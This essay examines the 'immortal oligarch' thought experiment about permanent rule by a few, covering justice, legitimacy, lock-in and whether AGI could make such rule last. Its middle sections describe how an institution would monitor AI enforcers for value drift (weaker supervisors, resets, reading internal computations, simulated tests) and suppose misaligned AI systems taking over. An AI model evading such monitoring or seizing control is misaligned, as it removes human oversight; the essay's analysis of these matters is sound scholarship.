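# The Immortal Oligarch: What Permanent Rule by a Few Would Mean for Justice, Legitimacy and Lock-in

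## What is the immortal oligarch case?

The immortal oligarch case is a thought experiment in political philosophy about an oligarchy that never ends. In an oligarchy, a small number of people hold most of the power. Philosophers use such cases to work out what is wrong with concentrated power, and whether making it permanent makes the wrong worse. Writers on the very long-term future have a more practical interest, since some of them think such a world could come about.

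In the immortal oligarch case, a small group of people controls everything, including land, factories, courts, police and the army. Everybody else lives under arrangements the group has chosen. The rulers do not age, and nobody can kill them, vote them out or defeat them in war. No foreign country remains for dissatisfied subjects to move to. Unless the rulers decide otherwise, they will keep this control for as long as civilisation lasts.

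Few readers will like that world, but their reasons may differ. One reader expects the rulers to be cruel. Another objects to anyone holding so much power, even for a year, and considers its permanence a detail. Both object to the case as it stands, but they would disagree if the rulers were generous. The case is philosophically useful because we can make such changes and see which objections remain.

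### Where it comes from

"The immortal oligarch" is a label for a family of cases that several writers have built separately and for different purposes. It has no founding text, unlike the trolley problem, which goes back to a 1967 essay by the philosopher Philippa Foot. This may be partly due to a gap in the field. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, found almost no political philosophy that engages explicitly with longtermism, the view that we should give significant moral weight to effects on the distant future. Longtermists worried about a totalitarian government making its power permanent, while political philosophers, who had the theories of justice and legitimacy, mostly looked at the nearer term.

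The closest statement of the case is by the philosopher William MacAskill, in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. He imagines that Stalin had been able, in the 1950s, to upload his mind to a computer or train an AI to imitate his personality very closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and copied himself until every member of the Politburo, the police and the army was Stalin. MacAskill concludes that such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. The example removes two ordinary threats to a dictator, his own death and the disloyalty of his supporters, though the copies might not get along with one another. A shorter version appears in the online post *Against immortality?*, which notes that many repressive dictators die of natural causes. It argues that if they had been immortal,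 one of them would have been much more likely to conquer the world and keep it.

Six years before MacAskill's essay, the economist Paul Krugman (2019) wrote a New York Times column, "Billionaires Shouldn't Live Forever", as if from the late 2060s. A treatment against ageing exists, but it costs so much that only a handful of the very rich can have it. Most people call them "evergarchs". They were hungry for power to begin with, and they have had decades longer than any earlier plutocrat to build connections, buy influence and hide their money from the tax authorities. The narrator wants the state to ban the treatment and let the evergarchs grow old, arguing that a decent society needs its citizens to have some basic things in common. *Life Extension and Civic Virtue* (Blake, 2025) makes a similar but more sober argument that when the rich can expect to live far longer than the poor, people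 no longer share the milestones of a life, and civic virtue suffers.

### What can vary

The copied Stalin and the evergarchs differ in nearly every respect that could matter. Stalin in a sense rules alone, however many bodies he has, whereas the evergarchs are a class whose members argue about politics. The number of rulers matters if disagreement among them does some good. MacAskill thinks it does, because moral progress often depends on people having to justify their views to opponents, and a sole dictator never has to face an opposing view. Ten immortal rulers would at least have to listen to one another, though their subjects might gain little if all ten agreed to exclude everyone else from decision-making.

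The oligarchs' control may also be more or less complete. Krugman, writing in 2026, cites a New York Times analysis in which 300 billionaires supplied 19 percent of political contributions in the 2024 American election. That is a lot of influence for 300 people, but far from total control. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, counts almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections and still finds power substantially distributed. The imaginary rulers could control the whole world or a single country, and the army or only the property. Much depends on whether their subjects have anywhere else to go.

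Duration is complicated because the word "immortal" conflates how long control lasts with whether the same people hold it throughout. As Krugman's narrator observes, dynasties often lasted for centuries while individual dynasts died. Conversely, rebels might overthrow a council of ageless rulers after a decade.

The oligarchs' treatment of their subjects can range from exploitation to great generosity. R. M. Hare considered a generous case in a paper on slavery from the late 1970s. As *Slaves and Citizens* (Clark, 1985) summarises it, Hare imagined a land called Juba, where a benevolent elite manages slave plantations for the good of all. The masters use no cruel punishments, and free but impoverished people from the neighbouring island of Camaica regularly ask to become slaves. Hare held that in such circumstances it would be right not to abolish slavery. He thought the circumstances unlikely,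 since real masters would treat slaves badly and their consciences would slowly decay, and he held that slavery is wrong because of the misery it generally causes. Juba closely resembles the immortal oligarchy because Hare defines a slave as someone whose rights, if she has any, come solely from laws she has no part in making, and who has no right of appeal against her owner. Apart from the word "owner", this definition also fits the oligarchs' subjects.

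The case can easily be described without saying how the rulers came to power, but it is hard not to think about it. They may have staged a coup, won an election and then abolished elections, or bought everything piece by piece from willing sellers. Someone who thinks people are entitled to whatever they acquired fairly will judge these worlds differently, even if life in them is identical once the rulers have complete control.

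The rulers may also differ in whether they can give up their power. MacAskill allows that a global dictator might later cede power or reflect at length on his values. Rulers who can resign but do not are continually choosing to stay in power. If they have destroyed their ability to resign, they made that choice once, long ago, and their subjects can no longer persuade them to resign.

### Four versions

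These features can be combined in many ways, but four versions cover most of the arguments, and two of them need explaining. In the shaped-approval version, the subjects approve of their rulers because the rulers formed their values. MacAskill expects something like this under a future dictatorship that can design most of its own population. In the rule-bound version, a fixed constitution holds control permanently and no person rules. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that institutions built on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could uphold a chosen set of values for millions of years. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

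| Version | Who or what holds control | Position of the subjects | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | A small group | The rulers exploit or mistreat them | MacAskill's copied Stalin |
| Kind | A small group that answers to nobody | The rulers treat them well | Hare's Juba |
| Shaped-approval | A small group | They approve of the rulers, who formed their values | MacAskill's designed population |
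| Rule-bound | A fixed constitution | It depends on what the constitution requires | The AGI-based institutions of Finnveden and colleagues |

The versions can overlap. Rulers who have shaped their subjects' values may treat them well or terribly, and an outsider could not tell which from the subjects' approval.

### Justice, legitimacy, domination and lock-in

Objections to these worlds draw on several ideas that are easy to confuse. Justice concerns what people owe one another and, in politics, how institutions should distribute rights, opportunities and goods. Legitimacy is the right to rule. A government can lack this right even if people obey it and sincerely believe it is entitled to rule. A ruler might also distribute everything justly and still lack it. Domination means being subject to a power that can interfere with you at will, even if, like a slave with a lenient master, you never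 experience that interference.

Entrenchment means making a power or a rule hard to remove, to any degree and for any length of time. A constitution that requires a two-thirds majority for amendments modestly entrenches its clauses. The evergarchs have entrenched themselves much more deeply, although the public may now be furious with them and a ban on their treatments is conceivable.

Lock-in is a stronger and more technical notion. Finnveden and colleagues define it as a drop in uncertainty about some important feature of humanity's long-term future. Lock-in occurs at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and significantly less afterwards, so that far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability. Suppose ten political orders each have a one-in-ten chance of prevailing in the end. If some event leaves two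 of them with roughly even odds and the other eight with almost no chance, lock-in has occurred, although nobody yet knows which of the two will win.

The probabilities Finnveden and colleagues have in mind here are those that a hugely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours. This observer would still treat such things as the weather and the DNA of future people as chance. They are particularly concerned with global value lock-in, in which all powerful actors come to hold values from a much reduced range and are very unlikely ever to adopt others. They call it permanent if it lasts until the civilisation ends. They also count shorter episodes if these last at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the future is.

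Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives an older definition of lock-in, in which key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid it because one would have to specify who has which options, which is difficult when, for instance, somebody has created beings who do not want the change. MacAskill objects that it would exclude rulers, such as the oligarchs, who shape society to their liking indefinitely, since they could change their minds but won't. He regards them as among the central cases the word ought to cover.

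Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the probabilistic definition of lock-in. It groups a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions with a thoughtful society that is unlikely to change its mind because it has already reflected so much. Lock-in also isn't necessarily bad, and they suggest that some basic human rights might be worth securing for a very long time.

### Changing one feature at a time

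Dowding (2022), in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, uses Foot's essay as a model of how philosophers compare cases. Foot compared two stories. In one, a judge can prevent a bloody riot only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the other, the driver of a runaway tram can steer away from five workers on one track towards a single worker on another. In both stories somebody dies so that others may live, but Foot thought the killing was wrong only in the judge's case. She explained the difference by distinguishing between avoiding injury and bringing aid. The driver will kill either one person or five, whereas the judge would kill one person to rescue others from the mob.

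Judith Jarvis Thomson then replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, who kills nobody if he does nothing. Foot's distinction no longer separated the cases, but Thomson's judgement stayed the same, so she concluded that the distinction could not explain it.

The same procedure applies to the oligarchs. We start from the harsh version and make the rulers kind. If the objection disappears, it was an objection to cruelty. If part of it survives, we keep the rulers kind and either shorten their rule to ten years or let their subjects dismiss them, to see which change removes the rest. Thaler (2018) reports in *Unhinged Frames* that Frances Kamm, a prominent user of the method, speaks of a "technique of equalizing cases". Jeff McMahan values imaginary cases because they filter out details that distract or confuse our intuitions.

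Most philosophers who work this way treat their reactions to cases as open to revision. They adjust their judgements and general principles until they fit together, a procedure known as reflective equilibrium. *Directed reflective equilibrium* (2020) adds guidance about the order in which to consider different types of case. Order could matter here, because somebody who considers the kind version right after Stalin may judge it more severely than somebody who considers it right after Juba.

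A more serious worry is that people may not be judging the case as described. Dowding discusses a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Virtually everyone Haidt asked called it wrong. When pressed for reasons, people mentioned the danger to any child or the psychological damage to the pair, though the story had ruled out both. Readers could easily make the same mistake about the version of the case in which the immortal oligarchs are kind. Their ideas of unlimited power come from real tyrants, so they may still expect purges even when told that these rulers are kind. That expectation is reasonable enough as a forecast. MacAskill thinks that the people likely to become global dictators are more prone than others to sadism, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.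 But a forecast about which rulers we would probably get does not explain what would be wrong with kind ones.

The usual reply is to compare pairs of cases that differ in one feature. If distrust of tyrants affects our judgments of both cases equally, it cannot explain why we judge them differently. Joshua Greene's trolley experiments, which Dowding cites, show the advantage of this method. About four-fifths of people approved of the bystander's turning the trolley, but fewer than a third approved of saving the five in the comparison cases. People never agreed unanimously about any single case, but the size of the drop still has to be explained by what changed between them.

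The reply is weaker than it looks when applied to permanence. Suppose a reader compares kind rulers who govern for ten years with kind rulers who govern for ever, and finds the endless reign worse. The reader may object to permanence itself. But a reader who privately gives the rulers a 1 percent chance of turning cruel in any given year would reach the same verdict without that objection. On that assumption, the rulers have about a 90 percent chance of staying kind for ten years, about 37 percent for a century, and almost none for a millennium. Distrust therefore counts more against the endless reign than against the ten-year one. Asking readers for their reasons and discarding any that depend on the rulers going bad helps, but people are not always good at reporting why they object to something.

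Another difficulty is that a change that makes no difference in one case may still matter in another. James Rachels described two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One does it, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by. Neither man seems worse than the other, and Rachels inferred that the bare difference between killing and letting die cannot matter in euthanasia either. As *The Significance of Value Additivity* reports, Shelly Kagan objected that arguments of this form rely on a hidden assumption that value is additive, so that a feature that contributes nothing in one setting contributes nothing in any other. That assumption could easily fail for permanence, since making a ruler ageless may matter very little when his subjects can soon vote him out but a great deal when they cannot.

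Some critics doubt that anything learned from such a strange world applies to ours. Dowding holds that the more fantastic a story is, the more its author leaves unspecified and the less we can trust our reactions to it. He also thinks that cases that stipulate certainty do not apply to real life, where nothing is certain. The immortal oligarch case has this fault when it assumes that the rulers can never lose control. The philosophical arguments lose little if we assume instead that the rulers will very probably keep control for a very long time.

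Thaler would still ask whether such a world is "possible for us, here and now", because he thinks only such cases help people judge real problems. He distinguishes two kinds of people who defend the use of extreme cases in the debate about torture. "Realists" think the ticking bomb case, in which a captured terrorist knows where the bomb is, exaggerates something that does occasionally happen. "Clarificationists" use the case only to isolate a moral question and do not mind whether it ever happens. The immortal oligarch case and others like it are used in both ways. Hare thought Juba unlikely, but he needed it only to be conceivable. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will shape the very long-term future, and a global concentration of power is one of the possible causes. It therefore matters a good deal for his purposes whether anyone could in fact hold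 on to power for so long.

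## Could a small group keep control for ever?

Nobody has come close to holding power for ever. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies destroyed it. Anyone who thinks the oligarchs could last longer has to explain why they would escape whatever brought down everybody else.

Finnveden and colleagues took up this question in *AGI and Lock-in* in October 2022. They begin with the usual causes of a regime's fall. Foreign countries invade or set a tempting example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people elsewhere were so obviously richer and happier. Leaders die, and their successors want something different. New technology favours new values, as when the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Sometimes the army or the public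 rebels. A future regime might avoid all of these. A world government would have no foreign enemies, ageless rulers would need no successors, and machines that shared the rulers' goals would not join a coup. Inventions would stop upsetting the social order once there was nothing important left to invent, and a regime far ahead of everyone else might be safe from such upsets long before that.

MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably at first but always settles in one slot. The analogy shows only that a stable future can follow a turbulent past, not that one is likely to.

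Finnveden and colleagues discuss what would be feasible after AGI is invented, and say little about whether anyone would want to try it. An institution that lasted for millions of years would have to record its values, act on them faithfully and defend itself. It is hardest to establish that the institution could act on its values faithfully.

### Recording the rulers' values

Writing preserves values badly. The people who wrote the Bible did not record enough of their views for us to know what they would have thought about dilemmas that modern technology has created. The oligarchs could instead leave behind a mind for officials to consult about unforeseen problems. It might be a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think as that person would. If nobody knows how to make one, the oligarchs could spend years explaining their values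 to an AGI, going through odd cases until it could predict their answers.

Stored data decays, but redundancy can make errors extremely rare. Suppose each copy of a binary digit has a 1 percent chance of flipping each year, independently of the others, and a machine compares the copies annually and restores the majority value. The majority goes wrong about once in 3,400 years with three copies, and about once in 100,000 years with five. The risk falls exponentially as the number of copies grows, and modern error-correcting codes do the same with far less storage. Calculations also need protection, but this takes relatively little extra work. If a machine performs each part of a calculation several times on separate hardware and takes the most common result, a calculation of *w* steps requires work in proportion to *w* log *w*.

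These figures assume that errors occur independently, but a meteor that hit a data centre would destroy every copy inside it. The oligarchs would therefore keep copies all over the world and replace any they lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then erase their values. Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of their argument solid. Their confidence seems justified, because engineers already understand the methods.

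### Delegating enforcement

A perfect record of the oligarchs' wishes is useless unless somebody carries them out. Human officials have ambitions of their own, so the oligarchs would give the essential jobs to AGI systems. These would have to be "aligned" with the institution's goal. Finnveden and colleagues use the word to mean that the systems pursue the goal competently and that any failures are honest mistakes, never actions aimed against the institution.

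Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but the oligarchs only need to solve an easier version of the problem. They can make do with machines of roughly human intelligence. They can also use slow and expensive methods of checking those machines, because they can stop anybody else from building cheaper and less trustworthy ones. And the machines may not need to share the oligarchs' values perfectly. Rulers who expect to pass power down through many generations of imperfectly taught heirs might rather hand it over once, to an imperfectly matched machine that never has to pass it on.

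Identical copies of a ruler can still fight one another. A copy of Stalin starts out with exactly Stalin's goals, but many human goals are about oneself, so each copy wants its own comfort and its own position at the top. Human minds also change their values in ways that serve no purpose for the institution. Finnveden and colleagues think newly designed systems would give the designers more control, which suggests that a regime run by copies of its ruler may be among the less stable kinds of immortal regime.

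They assume that people will solve alignment given enough time and effort, but they do not predict that this will happen soon enough. If nobody solves it in time, they expect misaligned AI systems to take over. Their rule might last just as long, but it would not be a human oligarchy.

### Checking for drift

Even a machine that starts with the right goals may undergo value drift, which is unplanned change over time in the goals of a person, institution or AI system. Error correction protects against miscalculation, but it doesn't stop a computer that works perfectly from reasoning its way to different goals. A system that helps to run a country must keep learning about the world, and this learning may shift its goals if they are closely connected to the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be. The concepts used to state the goals may also change in meaning. For example, a machine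 ordered to protect the founders' families would eventually have to decide whether their digital copies are relatives.

The main defence is to keep an untouched copy of the original mind. When a difficult decision comes up, the institution starts this copy afresh, tells it what it needs to know and asks for a ruling. MacAskill likens this to replacing the Supreme Court's interpretation of the American constitution with a direct question to the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. The briefing might influence the ruling, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting many copies, presenting the evidence to each in a different order and letting them discuss the case. A verdict that depends on the order would be a sign that something had gone wrong.

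A majority vote can also deal with drift that is effectively random. Many systems with slightly different backgrounds judge the same question independently, and the sound ones outvote the few that have drifted. But this works only if the systems drift independently. If a single argument converts every system that encounters it, adding more voters doesn't make the vote any safer.

To guard against that kind of drift, the institution would need supervisors that know less than the systems they supervise. A research machine might study a dangerous subject for years while a fresh copy checks only its conclusions. Designers might also build tools that read a system's internal computations, so a supervisor could notice a change in its goals without hearing the argument that caused it. The institution could frequently reset its workers to a state it had already tested, and test them in simulated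 crises to find out how they would behave in real ones.

What counts as drift is not always obvious. Suppose the oligarchs never thought much about animals, and 500 years later their machines disagree about whether farming them is cruel. Both sides may have reasoned correctly from what the oligarchs left them. Finnveden and colleagues propose some warning signs. One is that the better-informed machine flatly contradicts a value that the founders stated clearly. Another is that a less-informed copy, given a fair summary of that machine's reasoning, is certain that the machine has broken a rule meant to be absolute. Sometimes no test will settle the matter. A sufficiently cautious institution could then choose a safe, if not ideal, option and keep its machines away from the subject afterwards.

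At its most extreme, this caution would mean banning philosophy, and perhaps new technology. An incoherent set of values could survive indefinitely if nobody examined it. But Finnveden and colleagues concede that everyone who reflects hard enough might eventually agree about how to behave. If so, rulers could preserve eccentric values for ever only by refusing to think about them. Repeatedly resetting and interrogating the machines might also do great harm if they have morally important interests, although that would not deter an unscrupulous regime.

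Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about alignment and drift than about the other parts of their argument. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot show that they have identified every possible source of change. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

### Surviving disasters and rivals

Toby Ord estimates the risk that a natural disaster will destroy humanity or permanently ruin civilisation this century at about 1 in 10,000. The greatest risks come from large asteroids, supervolcanoes and pandemics. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are dangerous mostly because they could throw up enough dust to block the sun for years and kill the plants everybody depends on. Machines with nuclear power or a large store of fuel could survive until the dust cleared, and the only viruses that could infect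 them are ones somebody wrote. In one or two billion years the sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life, and several billion years later the planet will be destroyed. The regime would have to move at least a few copies of itself to other solar systems before the planet was destroyed.

Finnveden and colleagues make strong assumptions when they turn to human rivals. They consider an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce as many loyal machines as it likes and wants to keep its position. Its machines could far outnumber its opponents and do all the work it depends on, so a general strike would not threaten it. Watching each person individually would be expensive. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, and the world had only enough of them to run a few million such machines.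 But they expect computing to become cheaper and society much richer, and they doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch everyone so closely. It would mainly have to stop others from acquiring comparable military power or leaving for parts of space it did not control.

They are less confident about computer security. A hack that would be a local nuisance in a decentralised world might be a global disaster if one centre controlled everything. They also point out that a regime nobody can overthrow by force could still let its population change it by voting.

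MacAskill thinks permanent control may be possible without total dominance. A single country could lock in its own constitution and keep a share of world power indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack. Defence's advantage has always ended when somebody invented a better weapon, but it might last if there were none left to invent. He suspects that star systems might be very hard to conquer, in which case whoever settled them first could keep them.

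Even complete control of Earth would not protect the oligarchs from aliens, who might be stronger than them at first contact. Finnveden and colleagues report that, according to the best available models, first contact is billions of years away. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space should make all but the nearest few dozen galaxies unreachable. An institution that controlled all of those galaxies by then would never meet an outsider again, though it would still eventually run out of usable energy.

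They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a regime that does not mind stagnation could avoid most sources of change. Leaving aside interference from aliens, they think a society could probably stay stable for a trillion years, and they suggest that even a more doubtful reader should give this at least a 20 percent chance of being possible. These estimates are for what well-resourced people could do if they had AGI, had solved alignment and faced no serious opposition. The last assumption seems to me the most generous, because it gives the oligarchs most of what they need to keep from the start.

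### Lock-in escape velocity

The oligarchs would not need perfect security at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years of rule very likely, then use those 20 years to secure a further 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The term fits because the Earth never stops pulling on a rocket, but the pull weakens fast enough that a sufficiently fast rocket never falls back. Hadshar likewise expects AI-enabled concentrations of power to reinforce themselves, since the people who hold such power will probably use their advantage in AI to secure it.

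The same process could preserve values after the people who held them have died. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may turn out to be an example. Their constitution has helped keep some liberal values alive for about 250 years. If America shapes the institutions that follow AGI and bases them on those values, its founders will have steered the very long-term future without the technology the oligarchs would need.

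MacAskill gives no probabilities for his successive terms, but it is easy to try some. After *n* terms, the rulers have been in power for 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years, so 20 terms take about 10.5 million years. Let *p*ₖ be the chance that they lose power during term *k*, given that they still had it when the term began. Their chance of surviving *n* terms is then

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ).

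The table gives the results for three invented patterns of risk, all of which start at 5 percent.

| Terms completed | Years in power | Risk stays at 5% | Risk halves each term | Risk is 5%, then 5%/2, 5%/3, 5%/4 … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 310 | 77% | 91% | 89% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 60% | 90% | 86% |
| 20 | 10.5 million | 36% | 90% | 83% |
| 37 | 1.4 trillion | 15% | 90% | 81% |
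| Without end | For ever | 0% | 90% | 0% |

If the rulers face a constant 5 percent risk of losing power each term, they are certain to lose it eventually, but they have about a 36 percent chance of lasting 10.5 million years. Each term is twice as long as the one before, so the risk per year halves from term to term, falling from about 0.5 percent in the first, ten-year term to about 1 in 100 million in the twentieth. At a constant 0.5 percent a year, they would have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting even a thousand years.

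If the risk halves each term, the rulers have about a 90 percent chance of never losing power. The chance that they ever lose it cannot exceed the sum of the separate risks, and 5 percent plus 2.5 percent plus 1.25 percent and so on adds up to only 10 percent. Permanent rule has a nonzero chance if, and only if, the risks sum to a finite number and no single term is certain to be the last. The risk in the right-hand column shrinks towards zero, but the rulers will still eventually fall, because the sum of 5 percent, 5/2 percent, 5/3 percent and so on grows without limit. This would be little help to their subjects, because more than half a million terms would have to pass before the rulers' chance of survival dropped below one half, and the universe would have run out of usable energy long before then.

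If the group's risk of losing power halves each term, about half of the total risk falls in the first ten years, so the chance of permanent rule depends heavily on the starting risk. Raising the starting risk from 5 percent to 20 percent lowers the chance of permanent rule to about 65 percent, and raising it to 50 percent lowers the chance to about 29 percent.

A small risk that never goes away reduces the chance of permanent rule even more. Ord's estimate for natural disasters comes to about one in a million per year. A regime that faced this risk and no other would have only about 3 chances in 100,000 of lasting 10.5 million years, so it matters a lot whether machines could survive a volcanic winter. A sceptic needs to find only one danger that the oligarchs cannot keep reducing, even if it is small in any particular century.

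### Evolution and decay

An evolutionary psychologist proposed such a danger in *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The psychologist argued that as long as people reproduce, natural selection will favour any trait that helps them under the regime, and these traits may include a talent for subverting it. The ruling families would change as well. Heirs inherit a random mixture of their parents' genes and sometimes marry badly, and a founder's exceptional qualities tend to fade within a few generations. The psychologist asked for any plausible account of how global oppression could last for more than a hundred generations, which at 25 years each is about 2,500 years, or eight terms on the doubling schedule.

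The argument about heirs does not apply to rulers who don't need any. Evolution among their subjects is a better objection, but it is slow. The forum's participants suggested several ways a regime might stay ahead of it, such as controlling who has children or altering people's genes to make them docile. One participant pointed out that multicellular animals have kept their own cells under control for several hundred million years. I think this comparison is less reassuring for the oligarchs than it sounds. Cancer kills a great many animals, and their species survive because other animals take their place. If a world government lost control of its subjects, there would be no other government like it to take its place.

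The psychologist then considered regimes run by AI systems. Predators and prey continually adapt to one another, and a cheetah that cannot respond to the gazelles' new tricks will starve. An AI system with fixed goals would be "static and brittle", and its victims would sooner or later find a weakness. A system that changed its goals to keep up would survive, but its rule would no longer be permanent in the sense that matters, because its goals would be different.

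One reply was that AI systems might develop too fast for humans to keep up, as other mammals have failed to keep up with us. The dilemma also fails to separate a ruler's goals from its methods. Cheetahs can evolve to run faster and still hunt gazelles. The scheme of resets and supervisors is similarly meant to let machines learn new tactics while keeping the same goals, although nobody can yet guarantee that the two will stay separate.

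Immortal oligarchs could change their minds about everything except who should be in charge, so a change of aims may not be enough to help their subjects. The psychologist noted that the Chinese Communist Party has moved from Mao's central planning to Deng's liberalisation and then to Xi's nationalism, and has remained in power throughout. Another participant objected that the party's claim to unlimited power had never changed. Neither remark is much evidence that rulers who adapt must lose control.

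Another question in the discussion was why such rulers would keep subjects at all. If machines can do all the work, docile workers are an expense. Farmers who could grow meat without animals would eventually stop keeping animals, and a regime that kept people only for their labour might similarly let them die out. This makes a lasting harsh version less likely, but only because its subjects might not survive. The argument does not count against the kind version, where the rulers keep other people because they care about them.

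Even if AGI would make some forms of lock-in more likely, one can doubt that any group could hold the same power in roughly the same form for ages. Organisations decay as they lose track of why they adopted a rule and protect bad habits that a competitor would punish. MacAskill counts the absence of competitors as a source of stability because nobody would be pressing a world government to change, but that also means nobody would be pressing it to repair itself. The oligarchs could reset their machines to an earlier state, but they might not want to reset themselves.

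### Rivalry among the rulers

Oligarchs also face threats from one another. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by some means other than natural death or a constitutional process. He could establish how 303 of them fell. Insiders from the leader's own circle, government or security forces removed 205, more than two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

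These figures do not give the risk of a coup in any one year, and they leave out dictators who died of natural causes. But they suggest that a popular uprising is probably not the main threat to the oligarchy.

Svolik explains the pattern by the lack of any independent authority that could enforce agreements between a dictator and his allies. The dictator can gain by taking power from the allies, and they can deter him only by threatening to remove him. Because they do not know whether a coup would succeed, they may let a small seizure of power pass. After several such seizures, he may be too strong for them to challenge. Svolik's earlier article, *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, models how this struggle can lead to either a contested dictatorship, in which the allies can still threaten the leader, or an established one, in which he has effectively monopolised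 power.

Stalin at first shared power with allies who could remove him, but he gained so much that they could no longer credibly threaten him. Svolik thinks this shift is rare but happens often enough to need explaining. Allies seldom bring down leaders who have got that far. A stroke killed Stalin, an uprising toppled Muammar Qaddafi, and a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein. Ageless rulers with loyal machines and no foreign enemies would have dealt with these sorts of threat. So if the feasibility argument works, it works best for a single ruler.

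A group of ten also faces the risk that one member will push the others aside. Even if the chance were only 1 percent in each decade, this would almost certainly happen within ten thousand years. Their subjects might hardly notice the change from a few rulers to one. Many coups merely replace one insider with another. When Leonid Brezhnev and his allies removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, for example, the Communist Party stayed in power. Rivalry threatens the whole system only if the rulers damage it while they fight, or if one of them seeks support from people outside the group.

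AGI might supply the independent authority that dictatorships have lacked. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that parties who distrust each other could jointly design AI systems to carry out a compromise, then give those systems the power to enforce it. MacAskill describes treaties between countries that would work this way, as long as each side could verify what the other's AI systems would do. Ten oligarchs could try the same thing, but the enforcer would not be independent if any one of them could alter it. If they could not alter it even by acting together, they would be living under a fixed constitution, which is the rule-bound version. Requiring all ten to agree to any change would keep the group in charge, but it would also give each member a permanent veto, and a member who could coerce the other nine would control everything.

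### How likely is it?

None of this shows that anyone will try to keep control for ever, but MacAskill thinks some people probably will, because rulers have often tried to entrench themselves and power is useful for almost any purpose. Rulers who expect to live indefinitely would also have a selfish reason to care about the distant future. Even people with good intentions might think it reckless to leave power for a fascist to take.

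Finnveden and colleagues add that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of it happening within a thousand years is about 63 percent. But the stable state need not be an oligarchy, since a democracy that had made itself impossible to overthrow would also count.

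*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that links to Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century, and that somebody solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. A reader who gives these two conditions together a 50 percent chance would get between 11 and 12 percent, plus whatever chance they see of a small group taking control in some other way.

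The figure comes partly from gut estimates and partly from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a large guess into smaller ones can expose inconsistencies, but it adds no independent evidence, and nonplus gives wide ranges. I would treat the 23 percent as one informed person's opinion. The figure covers sole dictators as well as groups, and it includes rulers who would treat everyone well.

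## How much does it matter that the rulers never die?

The oligarchs' immortality may matter less than it first seems, because a regime could hold power for a very long time even if all its members were mortal. Machines can enforce a constitution long after the people who wrote it have died, and a world government has no foreign enemies even if its ministers age and die.

On the other hand, every tyrant who wasn't killed by something else has died of old age. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes death as a "natural brake" on the persistence of values and power structures, since new generations replace the old. How well the brake works depends on what changes when powerful people die.

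### Succession as the weak point

Bryan Caplan, the economist who blamed the Soviet collapse on the party's loss of faith, made the political case in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. Totalitarian governments try to control every important part of their subjects' lives, and the main ones did not last. Hitler's fell in war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao's death. In extracts posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether future totalitarians could learn from their mistakes.

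Caplan's answer depends on who succeeds the ruler. A totalitarian state that competes with freer countries would fall dangerously far behind if it shielded its future leaders from the comparisons with those countries that demoralised Soviet party members. Eventually someone who no longer believes in the founder's project takes office. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps to solve the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government.

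Life extension would solve the problem by making successors unnecessary. Stalin had a research programme meant to make him immortal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Caplan gave an 80 percent chance that Stalin would still be in power if it had worked. His evidence is how quickly policy changed after Stalin died on 5 March 1953. By the end of that month, his successors had decreed an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. Caplan points out that suggesting some of the new policies would have got a person shot while Stalin was alive. He also thinks that nuclear weapons would have protected Stalin from the kind of invasion that ended Pol Pot's rule in Cambodia.

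Caplan gave the interview in 2018, so his 80 percent covers 65 years and implies a risk of about 0.34 percent a year. If that risk stayed constant, an ageless Stalin would have about a 50 percent chance of lasting 200 years and a 3 percent chance of lasting a thousand.

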